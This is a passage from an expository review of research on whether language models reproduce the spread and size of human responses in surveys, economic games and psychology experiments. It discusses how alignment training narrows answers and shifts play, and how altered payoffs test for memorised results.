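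The table gives two scores, calculated from the published differences between models. The distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for which lower is better. The other column is the behavioural Turing score minus the score of a program that answers at random. The behavioural Turing score is higher when a model gives answers that are common among people.

| Source of answers | Type | Distance from people (bits) | Turing score above random (points) |
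|---|---|---|---|
| Mammoth | Decision model | 0.24 | 10 |
| D1 Ultra | Decision model | 0.34 | 14 |
| Jev | Decision model | 0.38 | 12 |
| Perplexity | Decision model | 0.43 | 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Language model | 0.55 | 9 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | Language model | 0.55 | 15 |
| *Random program* | – | 0.66 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 1.27 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 1.61 | 12 |
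| GPT-6 Sol | Language model | 1.92 | 21 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 2.46 | 10 |

GPT-6 Sol was the best at giving typical answers, but it was almost three times as far from the human distribution as the random program. Using a thousand different personas did not make its answers varied enough. Telling models to act like a human did not change the overall result. Gemini 4 Argon and GLM 5.3 Flash were much closer to the human distribution, so a language model can come fairly close to the human spread on this task.

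In the economic games, the leading decision models were closer than language models to the human distribution in 79 of 80 comparisons. This overstates how well they match people, because their answers and people's were both widely spread. Depending on the model and the answer format, they ranged from 2.4 percentage points of the scale closer to people than the random program was to 7.2 points farther away. They were also worse than language models at giving typical answers, scoring 5 to 29 points lower on the Turing test. Researchers who use them in place of a language model therefore get more varied answers, but with some loss of accuracy about the most common choice.

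It is also unclear why decision models vary more. Language models also assign probabilities to words, and repeated sampling at temperature 1 recovers them, so reading the probabilities directly would not widen the spread of answers. The difference presumably comes from the decision models' training, but their developers have published few details.

### Changing jobs for a dollar

The clearest contrast between people and language models came from a field experiment that the economists Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais published in 2017. Applicants for call-centre jobs chose between a standard 40-hour office week and a different arrangement, such as flexible hours or the option to work from home. The wages varied, so an applicant might have to choose between $19 an hour in the office and $16.50 with the option to work from home.

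The share of human applicants who chose the flexible job fell gradually as it paid less. When Saxena and colleagues gave language models the same choices at 29 wage gaps, the models tended to choose one job every time up to a certain gap and the other job every time beyond it.

An invented example shows why a group of people and a single decision-maker produce such different curves. Suppose job applicants fall into four equal groups, willing to give up at most $0.50, $1.50, $2.50 and $3.50 an hour to work from home. If working from home costs $1 an hour in pay, 75% choose it, falling to 50% at $2 and 25% at $3. A model that always answers like an applicant with a $2 limit chooses to work from home every time at $1 and never at $3. Its limit is in the middle of the human range, but differs from an applicant's by an average of (1.50 + 0.50 + 0.50 + 1.50)/4 = $1 an hour. An employer who relied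 on this model would expect every applicant to accept $1 an hour less to work from home, but a quarter would refuse.

The decision models' curves were smoother than the language models', but even the best decision model was $1.14 an hour away from people, averaged over the five arrangements in the real experiment. The best language model was $1.55 away.

Both the underlying model and the method of answering seem to matter. AnyJev, a small decision model built on Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, had a distance of $1.46, compared with about $2.10 for Qwen3.5-4B itself when it wrote its answers without reasoning first. But AnyJev did little better than the random program in the spending survey and the games.

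Applicants also made choices that looked like mistakes, such as taking the less flexible job when it paid $5 an hour less. Mas and Pallais estimated that 25–30% of applicants were not paying attention and chose at random. This is about twice the share who made visible mistakes, because someone who chooses at random picks the better job half the time. The same method estimated zero inattention for all the language models, and an average below 10% for all but one of the decision models.

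The human curve was gradual because attentive applicants wanted different things. Inattention does not explain it, since Saxena and colleagues removed its estimated influence before making the comparison. A simulation needs to include inattention if an employer wants to predict the forms applicants will actually submit, but not if the employer wants to know how much applicants value working from home.

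### Differences between people and differences between runs

The variation in human answers has two parts. Statisticians measure each by its variance, the square of the standard deviation, because variances can be added:

variance of all answers = variance between people + average variance within a person.

Answers vary across a group partly because people have different typical answers, and partly because lapses, moods and indecision would make each person's own answer vary if they could answer afresh many times. Suppose people's typical answers on a rating scale have a standard deviation of 0.92 points, and each person's answers vary around their typical one with a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard deviation of all answers is then √(0.92² + 0.4²) = 1.0. Repeated runs of a model with one prompt correspond only to the variation within one person, so even a model that varied exactly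 as much as a person does would have a standard deviation of 0.4.

Personas are meant to supply the missing variation between people, but they can do so only if the model's answers differ from one persona to the next as much as real people's answers do. Personas based on age, income and education also leave out much of what makes two people disagree.

Running a model more times cannot correct an error that all the runs share. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) collected 1,261 conclusions from 276 papers in leading economics journals. For each conclusion, an OpenAI model read a description of the experiment and chose among the true result, its opposite and no relationship. It was right 78% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

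But the errors were concentrated on particular conclusions. On 71% of the conclusions almost every run was right, and on 18% almost every run was wrong. A researcher who took a majority vote would get that 18% wrong however many runs she used, so agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

### Narrow answers make standardised effects larger

A model's standardised effect can be too large because its answers vary too little, because it overestimates the change in the average, or both.

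The table shows the two causes separately, using the example of a message that raises people's average rating by 0.2 points. People's answers have a standard deviation of 1.0, so the human effect is 0.2 standard deviations.

| Change in the average | Standard deviation of 1.0 | Standard deviation of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 points | 0.4 | 1.0 |

Suppose a treatment changes people's average answer by 0.2 points, and their answers have a standard deviation of 1 point. The standardized effect is the change divided by the standard deviation, so it is 0.2. If a model predicts the same change but its answers have a standard deviation of 0.4 points, its standardized effect is 0.5, two and a half times the human one.

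Less varied answers can also turn a non-significant result into a significant one. With 50 participants in each of two groups, the standard error of the difference is one fifth of the standard deviation, or 0.2 points for people and 0.08 for the model. The same 0.2-point change is 1 standard error for people, which is not significant, but 2.5 standard errors for the model, which is significant.

Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, found this pattern in their 156 replications with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The models' effects were about two to three times as large as the human ones, and 68–83% of the effects that had not been significant in people were significant in the models. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, in which the effect of one factor depends on another.

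Cui and colleagues measured size with Fisher's *z*, which is also a standardised measure. It starts from *r*, the correlation between the condition a participant was in and the answer given. With two equal groups and a standardised effect of *d*,

*r* = *d* / √(*d*² + 4) and *z* = ½ ln[(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*)].

In the example above, the average changes by the same amount for people and for the model, but *z* is 0.10 for people and 0.25 for the model. Less varied answers alone could therefore make *z* two and a half times as large, which is within the range Cui and colleagues found. Their result therefore does not show that the models overestimated how far people's averages would move.

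Lower variation could fully explain the exaggerated effects only if the models varied about 0.4 times as much as people. The three 2026 models that Huang and colleagues tested in BehaviorBench varied, on average, between 0.53 and 0.70 times as much. If those ratios applied to a treatment experiment, they would make standardised effects 1.4 to 1.9 times as large.

An earlier version of the study by Cui and colleagues covered only GPT-4. The model's confidence intervals were narrower than the human ones for 97% of the effects. Its results were significant in 72% of the cases where the human result was not, and in about 91% of the cases where it was, as calculated from the published totals. A significant result from GPT-4 was therefore little help in predicting whether the human result was significant.

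Cui and colleagues point out that some of the unexpected effects may be real, because a human study can miss a weak effect when its participants' answers vary a lot. But a model can also react slightly to details that make no difference to people. Two experimental conditions always differ in their wording, and if a model's answers hardly vary, even a trivial shift in them becomes statistically significant. Only a larger human study can show whether the effect also exists in people.

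The most extreme example comes from Park and colleagues. People tend to see an expensive scarf as a more generous gift than a cheap coat, even if the coat costs more. The standardised effect was 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in text-davinci-003. Even if the model had rated the two gifts at opposite ends of the scale, an effect of 9.25 would require a standard deviation below 11% of the scale's length. In another study, people thought a teacher was slightly more likely to call on a student who had not prepared, an effect of 0.18. The model showed the opposite effect, at −2.49, so uniform answers can also make an effect look large when its direction is wrong.

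Inflated effects matter most when researchers use a model for a pilot study. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d*, an experiment needs about 16/*d*² participants in each group. A researcher who relied on the model's effect of 0.5 would recruit 64 people per group, but detecting the human effect of 0.2 requires 400. With 64, she would have only about a 20% chance of detecting it.

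### Uniform answers can also hide an effect

If an AI model gives the same answer in every run of both conditions, the measured effect is zero. In one Many Labs 2 study, 49% of participants said they would travel to a distant shop to save a fixed amount on a cheap item, compared with 32% when the same saving was on an expensive one. In the simulation by Park and colleagues, the model chose to go in every run of both conditions, so it showed none of the 17-percentage-point difference found among people.

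Cui and colleagues found much lower replication rates in studies of race, gender and ethics. According to *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*, Tsinghua University's report on the project, the models tended to choose ethically safe answers even when the researchers told them to ignore social norms. This tendency may explain the lower rates, because a treatment has no effect if a model gives the safe answer in every condition.

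In the earlier GPT-4 analysis, the average effect size (*r*) was 0.32 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for people, a difference of 0.08. The difference was 0.17 lower in studies involving race or ethnicity than in other studies, a reduction larger than the average difference itself.

AI answers exaggerate effects on average, but not in every case. For 51% of the 499 effects in that analysis, the human effect was below GPT-4's confidence interval, meaning that GPT-4's effect was too large, but for 29% it was above the interval, meaning that GPT-4's effect was too small. GPT-4's effects also varied more from study to study than the human ones, with a standard deviation of 0.42 compared with 0.19. An AI's answers can therefore vary too little within an experiment even when its effects vary too much between experiments.

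### When the change itself is too large

Narrow answers on a rating scale do not inflate the difference between two averages, because that difference is not divided by the standard deviation. Some models still predict differences that are too large. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, reports that GPT-4's predictions for the 70 survey experiments of Ashokkumar and colleagues were on average about twice the size of the real effects.

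The predictions were still good at showing which treatments worked better, as the correlation of 0.85 in the earlier version by Hewitt and colleagues suggests. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. Bickley notes that combining the two worked better than using either alone. This would make sense if people and the model tend to make different mistakes.

Correlations were lower in a second set of 15 very large experiments with 606 effects, but similar to those of pooled expert forecasts. The first set contained only survey experiments, so its high correlation may not hold for other kinds of study.

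Human inattention could explain part of the overestimate. A participant who does not read a message cannot respond to it, so if a share *i* of participants ignores the treatment,

measured effect = (1 − *i*) × effect on attentive participants.

If 28% of people ignored a message that moved everyone else by 4 points, the measured effect would be 2.9 points. A model that simulated only attentive people would predict 4 points, or 1.4 times the measured effect. Its prediction would be twice the measured effect only if half of the participants ignored the message. That is well above the 25–30% in the call-centre experiment, so inattention is unlikely to fully explain a twofold exaggeration unless survey participants are much less careful than job applicants.

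When the outcome is a choice, a model that lacks the differences between people can distort even the raw effect. In the invented job example, raising the cost of working from home from $1 to $3 an hour lowers the share of people who choose it from 75% to 25%. The model with a fixed limit of $2 goes from 100% to 0%, which is twice the human change. But if the cost rises from nothing to $1, a quarter of people change their minds and the model's choice stays the same. The size of the model's effect depends on whether the treatment crosses its limit, so some effects could be too large and others too small, as in the GPT-4 replications.

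A model may also respond too strongly to the treatment. In the Tsinghua University report, Li Ning, who led the study by Cui and colleagues, suggests that people's minds are full of distractions, while every simulated answer comes from essentially the same model. Li expects this to produce larger differences between groups and smaller differences within them. The prompt may also exaggerate effects, because it often consists of a few lines describing the participant, followed by the message being tested. That message may have little effect on a real participant, who has a lifetime of other information to draw on.

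Hoq and Weninger's experiment with headlines fits this explanation for one model but not for the others. They told each model the political views of the person it was simulating. On a scale from 0 to 10, people rated headlines that favoured their own side as 0.50 points more accurate than headlines that favoured the other side. The gap was 0.43 points for GPT-5.2, 0.18 for Gemma 2 and zero for Llama 3.2, so all three models understated how much political views affect accuracy ratings.

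Llama also reacted far too strongly to the credibility labels. Its partial eta squared was 56 times the human value, but because that measure grows roughly with the square of an effect, Llama's reaction was about eight times as strong as people's in standard deviations. Narrow answers alone would explain this only if Llama's ratings varied about one eighth as much as people's. GPT-5.2 and Gemma did not overreact to the labels.

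## Does training produce the differences?

Alignment training is probably the main reason models' answers vary so little. Its effect on the average answer is less consistent. After this training, one model appealed to benevolence far more often in family conflicts, but a group of small open models cooperated less in long repeated games. Some human-like biases depend more on the pretrained model than on the instructions later used to train it, so the original training text may also be responsible.

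Alignment training usually has two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, people or automated judges compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. Developers may also reward correct solutions to problems, as they do for reasoning models.

### How approval changes the answers

Preference training turns the raters' comparisons into a reward, a number for each possible answer. The usual method sets the gap between two rewards by the share of raters on each side:

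reward of A − reward of B = ln(share preferring A / share preferring B).

Training then searches for the answer probabilities that maximise

average reward − β × (divergence from the earlier model).

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler measure described earlier, and β is the penalty weight, which sets how costly it is to depart from the model as it was before this step. Making A slightly more likely gains the difference in reward, but adds a penalty of β times the change in the logarithm of A's odds. The best balance is where the two are equal. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) states, this gives

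new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β).

Suppose that before preference training, a model playing the dictator game with $10 keeps everything 60% of the time and splits the money equally 40% of the time. If 80% of raters prefer the equal split, the rewards for the two answers differ by ln 4, or about 1.39. Training then multiplies the odds of an equal split by 4 if β is 1, and by 4¹⁰, or about a million, if β is 0.1.

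| Penalty weight β | Shares equally | Average gift | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Before preference training* | 40% | $2.00 | $2.45 |
| 1 | 73% | $3.64 | $2.23 |
| 0.5 | 91% | $4.57 | $1.40 |
| 0.1 | 99.9999% | $5.00 | Under $0.01 |

The average rises because most raters like the equal split, and would fall if they preferred the model to keep the money. The spread depends on the weight of the penalty, and hardly changes at a weight of 1. However, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically use weights between 0.01 and 0.1. At those weights, the trained model almost never keeps the money, even though a fifth of the raters in this example would prefer that it did.

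Preference training also amplifies smaller majorities. If a model starts with two equally likely answers and 55% of raters prefer one, it gives that answer 88% of the time after training at a weight of 0.1. Only an exact tie leaves the old odds unchanged. Research cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that annotators tend to favour the answer the base model is already more likely to give, so ties may be rare even between equally good answers. Preference training would then make common answers even more common.

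Variety is lost because the usual penalty is too weak to preserve minority views. Slocum and colleagues blame the penalty itself, but removing it would reduce variety further, because the best strategy would then always be to give the answer with the highest reward.

The formula describes the ideal end point of preference training, which a real model may not reach. The example also assumes that raters judged this exact choice. If they never rated answers to a dictator game, the model would have to generalise a preference for fairness from ratings of other answers.

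The formula doesn't apply to supervised fine-tuning, which has no reward to maximise. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that supervised fine-tuning can make answers more or less varied than the examples, depending on the model and the data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) traces the loss of variety in sampled answers to training models to follow instructions. The model's next-token probabilities are already narrower, so the sampling method is not the only cause.

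### Which version predicts people better?

If alignment training pulls models towards approved behaviour, it should make them worse at predicting people who bluff or retaliate. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) tested this with 120 pairs of open models from 23 families. Each pair had a base model and an aligned model from the same developer.

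The test used 10,050 decisions that people had made in four kinds of repeated game. In bargaining, two players took turns proposing how to divide a sum that lost value with each round. In persuasion, a buyer decided for 20 rounds whether to trust a seller who profited from every sale. In negotiation, a buyer and a seller haggled over a price. The fourth kind consisted of ten-round versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the battle of the sexes.

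For each decision, Shapira and colleagues gave each model the rules and everything that had happened so far, then read the probabilities it assigned to the possible choices. They correlated these probabilities with what people did and counted the model with the higher correlation as the better predictor.

| Human decisions | Base model predicted better | Aligned model predicted better |
|---|---|---|
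| Repeated bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Repeated persuasion | 32 | 4 |
| Repeated negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma and battle of the sexes | 81 | 13 |
| One-shot games | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between lotteries | 28 | 62 |

Base models won 213 of the 235 comparisons in repeated games. Qwen models supplied 97 of the 235, and base models won 131 of the other 138. A comparison counted only if both models put at least 80% of their probability on valid choices and at least one had a correlation of 0.3 or more with human decisions. About half of the 480 possible comparisons failed these conditions. Other thresholds gave the same overall result.

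Prompt format did not explain the base models' advantage. Each model had received its usual format, plain text for base models and a chat layout for aligned ones. Base models still won 5.0 times as often as aligned ones when both received plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the chat layout, which the base models had never trained on. In bargaining and negotiation, base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons across ten wordings of the prompt, including some that asked the model to be selfish or to predict what a person would do. Four other wordings gave too few valid answers to compare.

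Aligned models predicted people better when there were no earlier rounds. They won by 4.1 to 1 in 2,416 one-shot games, with about 93,000 human decisions, and were ahead in all twelve types of game. They also won by 2.2 to 1 on 1,001 choices between lotteries.

In the first round of the repeated games, aligned models led by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. Of these leads, only the one in bargaining is unlikely to be due to chance. From the second round on, base models led by 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

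Shapira and colleagues conclude that alignment makes models better at predicting people who behave as theory recommends, and worse at predicting people who react to each other. In the one-shot games, human choices correlated at 0.62 with the game-theoretic prediction, compared with an average of 0.41 for aligned models and 0.28 for base models. If alignment had simply damaged the models' knowledge of human behaviour, aligned models should have done worse in the one-shot games too.

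The reversal may also come from the prompt, which usually contains a participant's earlier choices from the second round on. A base model is trained to continue a text in the way it has begun, so it may be better at extending one person's pattern of play. Shapira and colleagues leave open which feature of repeated games gives base models their advantage.

The study measures how well models predict human choices, not how they play. The models continued records of games that people had played, whereas a model playing for itself would create a different history. A correlation also doesn't show whether the aligned models accepted offers too often or too rarely. The results support the idea that alignment pulls models towards approved or textbook behaviour, but do not establish that it makes them more generous or cooperative than people.

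### A wider set of experiments

*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their later versions on hundreds of psychology experiments, using about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. Each model read the transcript of a participant's session and assigned a probability to every response.

Base models predicted the responses better than almost all of the versions trained from them. Models trained to follow instructions did worse than their base models by an average of 0.11 standard deviations, and reasoning models by 0.14. Both differences are small, but they had the same direction across three model families. For instruction-following models, the gap grew with each Qwen generation, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models improved over the same generations.

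Training must also have changed which answer some models gave the highest probability, so narrower answers do not fully explain the loss. Binz and colleagues found that models' most probable answers matched people's choices less often after training. If training had only made those answers more probable, they would have matched as often as before.

Two differences between the tests may explain why the aligned models did well on lotteries but worse here. Binz and colleagues used whole sessions, so most predictions could draw on the same person's earlier responses, as in the later rounds of a repeated game. They also scored the probability a model gave to each response, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. A model loses 4.6 points if it gives the person's actual choice a probability of 1%, compared with 0.7 if it gives that choice 50%. An aligned model could therefore rank lotteries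 by popularity more accurately but still score worse because it gives too high a probability to the choices it predicts.

### How models play before and after alignment

*Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on the models' own play. It tests each of seven small open models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after further training on preferences or other rewards. Copies of the same model played one another for 200 rounds.

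The table shows how often the models cooperated when they could see up to 40 past rounds. The figures are averages over the four main payoff levels, calculated from the published results.

| Game and cooperative choice | Base | After fine-tuning | After preference or reward training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods: contribute to the pool | 58% | 38% | 37% |
| Shared resource: take the smaller amount | 65% | 31% | 23% |
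| Donation: pay to benefit the others | 54% | 14% | 10% |
| Volunteer: pay so that everyone benefits | 76% | 47% | 40% |
| Assurance: join a project that needs enough members | 87% | 76% | 78% |

Training made the models less cooperative in all five games, whereas raters rewarding kindness would be expected to make them more cooperative. Most of the drop happened during supervised fine-tuning, before training used raters' preferences or any other reward.

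Some of the base models' cooperation may have been close to guessing. In the donation game they cooperated about 54% of the time, near the 50% expected from chance, whether a donation produced 2.4 times its cost in benefits or only 1.1 times. Guessing does not explain their 87% cooperation rate in the assurance game, however. In the public goods game, the later versions reduced their contributions more sharply than the base models when contributing became more expensive. Training may therefore have made the models more responsive to the payoffs, as well as less willing to cooperate.

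The models also reacted more strongly to past rounds after training. Liu and colleagues compared games in which the models saw the last 40 rounds with games in which they saw only the last two. The longer history lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point in base models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after preference or reward training. The researchers suggest that one defection may lead to more, because it becomes part of the record the other players respond to.

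Results from single decisions fit the approval explanation better. In a one-shot public goods game, models contributed 8.6 percentage points more often after preference or reward training than after fine-tuning alone. Over 200 rounds, this difference disappeared. A separate test gave both versions the same public goods decisions, with a 99% chance of another round. When past records were hidden, the models with only fine-tuning contributed about 58% of the time and those with further training about 63%. When the records were visible, the figures were 42% and 41%.

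Training did not always move play towards the game-theoretic prediction either. In the traveller's dilemma, each player claims an amount, and the lower claimant receives a bonus at the other's expense. In a single round, theory predicts the lowest possible claim, because each player wants to undercut the other. On a scale from 0 (lowest claim) to 100 (highest), the models' average claim rose from about 40 in the base versions to 67 after fine-tuning, then fell to 62.

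*Coopshift* had no human players, so it cannot show whether training moved the models towards people or away from them. The low cooperation rates contrast with those of the small open models described earlier, most of which cooperated in nearly every round of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. How often a model cooperates after training evidently depends on the game, its length and how the model was trained.

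Training did make one model's choices kinder in family dilemmas. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) tested models on situations in which the duties of two social roles conflict. In family conflicts, the share of OLMo 2's choices that favoured benevolence rose from 37% in the base version to 64% after supervised fine-tuning and 83% in the final version. In work conflicts, the share that favoured security rose from 55% to 82%, then fell to 78%. Here too, much of the change came from supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate examples, so raters' preferences cannot be the whole cause. The range of values behind the choices also narrowed.

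Training can also reward something other than kindness. *Reasoning Like an Economist* (2025) trained a small reasoning model on economics problems and then had it play games that were not in the training data. In the prisoner's dilemma, the model defected, which is the equilibrium choice, 95% of the time before this training and 100% after. Qwen2.5, an ordinary assistant model used for comparison, defected 85% of the time. This kind of training is a plausible reason why some reasoning models free-ride, but the starting model already defected so often that its rate could rise by only five points.

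### Biases that appear with instruction training

Training to follow instructions can also make a model look more human. In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) tested older models for three human biases, including the certainty effect, an excessive preference for sure outcomes.

In one example, people choose between an 80% chance of $4,000 and a certain $3,000. The gamble is worth $3,200 on average, but most people take the certain sum. When both chances are divided by four, to 20% for $4,000 and 25% for $3,000, people tend to prefer the larger prize. Someone who follows expected utility theory would choose the same prize both times, because the ratio between the two chances has not changed.

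The researchers measured how much more often a model chose the smaller prize when that prize was certain. A score of 0 means no effect and 1 is the maximum. The original GPT-3 scored 0.00, text-davinci-002 scored 0.24 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.67. Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.03 in its base version and 0.29 in the version trained on instructions. Other biases generally grew too, though not in every model. These results fit Bini and colleagues' conjecture that human feedback makes models' preferences more human-like.

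A base model can score near zero without being rational, because a model that ignores the content of a question can't show a bias that depends on that content. In the questions about products, for example, the original GPT-3 almost always chose the last option on the list, whatever it was.

At least one base model seems to have had the bias before instruction training. Itzhak and colleagues added a few unrelated examples to the prompt, such as a choice between a white and a black shirt, to show the models the format. The base Mistral model's certainty score then rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the instruction-trained version's score without examples. Instruction training may therefore have revealed the bias by teaching the model to answer the question, rather than created it. The other base models' scores stayed low, so this explanation may not apply to them.

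### Could the original text be responsible?

The rival account is close to Teo's idea that models learn the standard solutions to well-known games from pretraining text. That text also contains plenty of advice, but people seldom write down the ordinary choices they make without much thought. A model could therefore learn more about how people recommend behaving than about how they actually behave, even without training on human ratings of its answers.

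In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) found an error of the kind this account predicts. They asked models which of two gambles a person would choose, using 9,831 problems that people had already answered. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always choosing the gamble that pays more on average. The correlation for people's actual choices was only 0.48. When GPT-4o made the choices itself, again reasoning step by step, the correlation was 0.90.

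The result depended heavily on whether GPT-4o reasoned before answering. When it answered straight away, its predictions had a correlation of only 0.28 with the higher-paying gamble. Their correlation with people's actual choices was 0.48, compared with 0.61 when it reasoned. The model could also predict less rational behaviour. When the researchers asked it what monkeys would choose, its predictions were closer to people's actual choices than when they asked it what people would choose.

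Liu and colleagues suggest that models get a false impression of how people act because editing removes mistakes from published text. But human ratings of models' answers could also explain their results. Psychologists have found that people expect others to be more rational than they are. When GPT-4o inferred what someone wanted from their choices, its inferences had a correlation of 0.97 with people's. Raters who expect people to be rational might reward answers that describe them that way. All the models in the study were aligned, so the study can't separate the effects of the text from those of the ratings.

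Comparing a base model with its aligned version is a more useful test, because a difference already present in the base model must come from pretraining, while one that appears only later points to alignment. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) used this comparison to study a gap between moral judgement and action in OLMo 3. The base model gave the wrongful option 4.1 percentage points more probability when it had to act than when it had to judge, so alignment did not create the gap. Preference training did not widen the gap, but it made the model 1.1 points more likely to choose the option that benefited it, even when nothing was at stake. The researchers warn that the base model's prompt format makes its result hard to compare directly with the aligned model's.

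The same logic is less reliable when a difference is missing from the base model. In the experiment with Mistral, a bias that seemed absent appeared once the prompt included examples. Researchers therefore need to check that the base model can do the task before attributing a new behaviour to alignment.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models' biases come from pretraining or from the instructions they are trained on afterwards. They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and Google's T5-11B, and trained each on the same two sets of instructions. They repeated every combination three times with different random settings, then measured 32 biases. Models trained on the same instructions should have similar biases if the biases come from the instructions, whereas models with the same pretraining should have similar biases if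 they come from pretraining.

The pretrained model mattered more than the instructions. The researchers measured how clearly the models fell into groups, using a score that is near zero when the groups overlap and 1 when they are completely separate. The score was 0.104 when the models were grouped by pretrained model, 0.028 when they were grouped by instructions and 0.014 when they were grouped at random. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had trained showed the same pattern.

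Even the best score is low, so the groups overlapped a good deal. The two original models differ in both design and training text, and either could account for their different biases. The experiment swapped only instructions, so it provides little evidence about the effects of human ratings. It does show that instructions alone explain these biases poorly, at least in small and now rather old models.

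Training a model on new text is a more direct way to test whether text can change behaviour. *Social Priors* (2026) trained an already aligned 32-billion-parameter OLMo model on texts that portrayed AI users as prosocial, self-advancing, task-focused or antisocial. In all 240 multiple-choice answers about users' motives, the trained models chose the portrayal they had been trained on. The researchers also measured trust and gifts in a $10 dictator game, and report that the portrayals affected the models' trust and cooperation. Text can therefore shape social behaviour without ratings, but this does not prove that the much larger and more varied text used in pretraining caused the gaps between models and people.

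Both accounts can be true of the same model, because the formula for preference training multiplies the pretrained model's probability for an answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. Suppose pretraining gives the equal split a probability of 1%. If 80% of raters prefer it and the penalty weight is 0.1, its probability rises to 99.99%. If raters are evenly divided, it stays at 1%. Ratings should therefore dominate where most raters agree, while the pretrained model should matter more where they have no clear preference.

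Raters also can't easily see some biases. They can tell whether a single answer is fair, but the certainty effect shows up only when answers to two different questions are compared. Preference training can reward a fair answer directly but has no obvious way to reward or punish this inconsistency. This could explain why such biases survive from pretraining while generosity changes with alignment.

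The one-shot games of Shapira and colleagues also suggest that training text and alignment both contribute. Base and aligned models were trained on much the same textbooks, yet the aligned ones were closer to the game-theoretic prediction. The textbooks may have supplied the solution, and alignment may have made the models more likely to use it. Tests for remembered experiments can help show how much of the result comes from familiar problems, but not which stage of training makes a model rely on them.

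A better-controlled experiment would be to pretrain versions of the same model on different text, for example with more or fewer records of ordinary choices, and then give every version the same alignment training. Itzhak and colleagues considered varying the pretraining text this way but judged it too expensive.

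## Do the differences survive changes in the test?

Some differences between AI models and people persist when the experiment changes, but many findings about a single model do not. Models may have memorised famous experiments from their training text, their answers may change with the wording or layout of the prompt, or they may face a different task from the one people faced. Any of these problems can add noise to the results, and some can shift many models' results in the same direction, making a flaw in the test look like a general difference between AI and people.

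### Changing the payoffs of a famous game

A responder who refuses an offer of 20 points out of 100 in the ultimatum game may dislike the unequal split. But a language model's training data probably includes reports that people refuse such offers, so the model could be repeating that result, and researchers cannot tell from the standard game which explanation is right.

In SILICA, the test of twelve open models, Bin Tareaf included a version in which a responder who rejects an offer receives 40 points instead of nothing. A responder who wants as many points as possible should reject anything below 40, while one who copies people would reject only offers below about a third of the pot. Their choices would differ only for offers between roughly 30 and 40 points.

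In the original design, copies of the same model both made and answered the offers, and seven of nine models never offered an amount in that range. Bin Tareaf then gave every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points, twenty times each.

Only R1-Distill-7B, the one reasoning model, switched from rejecting offers to accepting them at the right point for the new payoffs. It rejected offers of up to 37 points in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. Overall, 98% of its decisions were the better choice under these payoffs. The median model's figure was 61%, lower than if it had rejected every offer, because rejection was the better choice for six of the nine offers.

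The other models went wrong in different ways. Qwen3-14B raised its threshold, but only from 25 to 33. Qwen2.5-14B lowered its threshold from 33 to 10, so it became less willing to refuse even though refusing had become worthwhile. Three models had no clear threshold with the new payoffs. One of them, Qwen3-8B, accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when it could have had 40.

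Qwen3-32B looks most like a model that has memorized the human result. It had no threshold for accepting offers in the standard game, but had one at 30 when the payoffs changed. It accepted offers of 33 and 37 in the changed game, giving up 7 and 3 points respectively.

A mild concern for the other player fits a threshold of 30 as well as memory does. If the proposer still gets nothing after a rejection, accepting 33 points raises the proposer's payoff from 0 to 67. Suppose a responder doesn't mind being behind and her β, the weight on being ahead in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, is 0.2. Rejecting is then worth 40 − 0.2 × 40 = 32 to her, so she rejects 30 and accepts 33, as Qwen3-32B did.

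The repeated prisoner's dilemma gave clearer evidence of memory. In one version, Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperating earned a player more in every round, whatever the other player did. Qwen3-32B never defected in the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of final rounds. Three of ten models defected in the last round, even though doing so only lost them points. Theory and human experiments both associate the last round with defection when the game has its usual payoffs.

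Memory could shift the behaviour of models from different developers in the same direction, because they learn from many of the same texts, but the direction would depend on what they remember. Models that remember theory would act more selfishly than people, while models that remember human results would look more human in famous games than in new ones. Recognising a game may also make a model more generous, since models gave less when the Federal Reserve researchers disguised the dictator game as a currency trade. In SILICA, though, only a few models showed clear signs of memory. More often, the models responded badly to the new payoffs.

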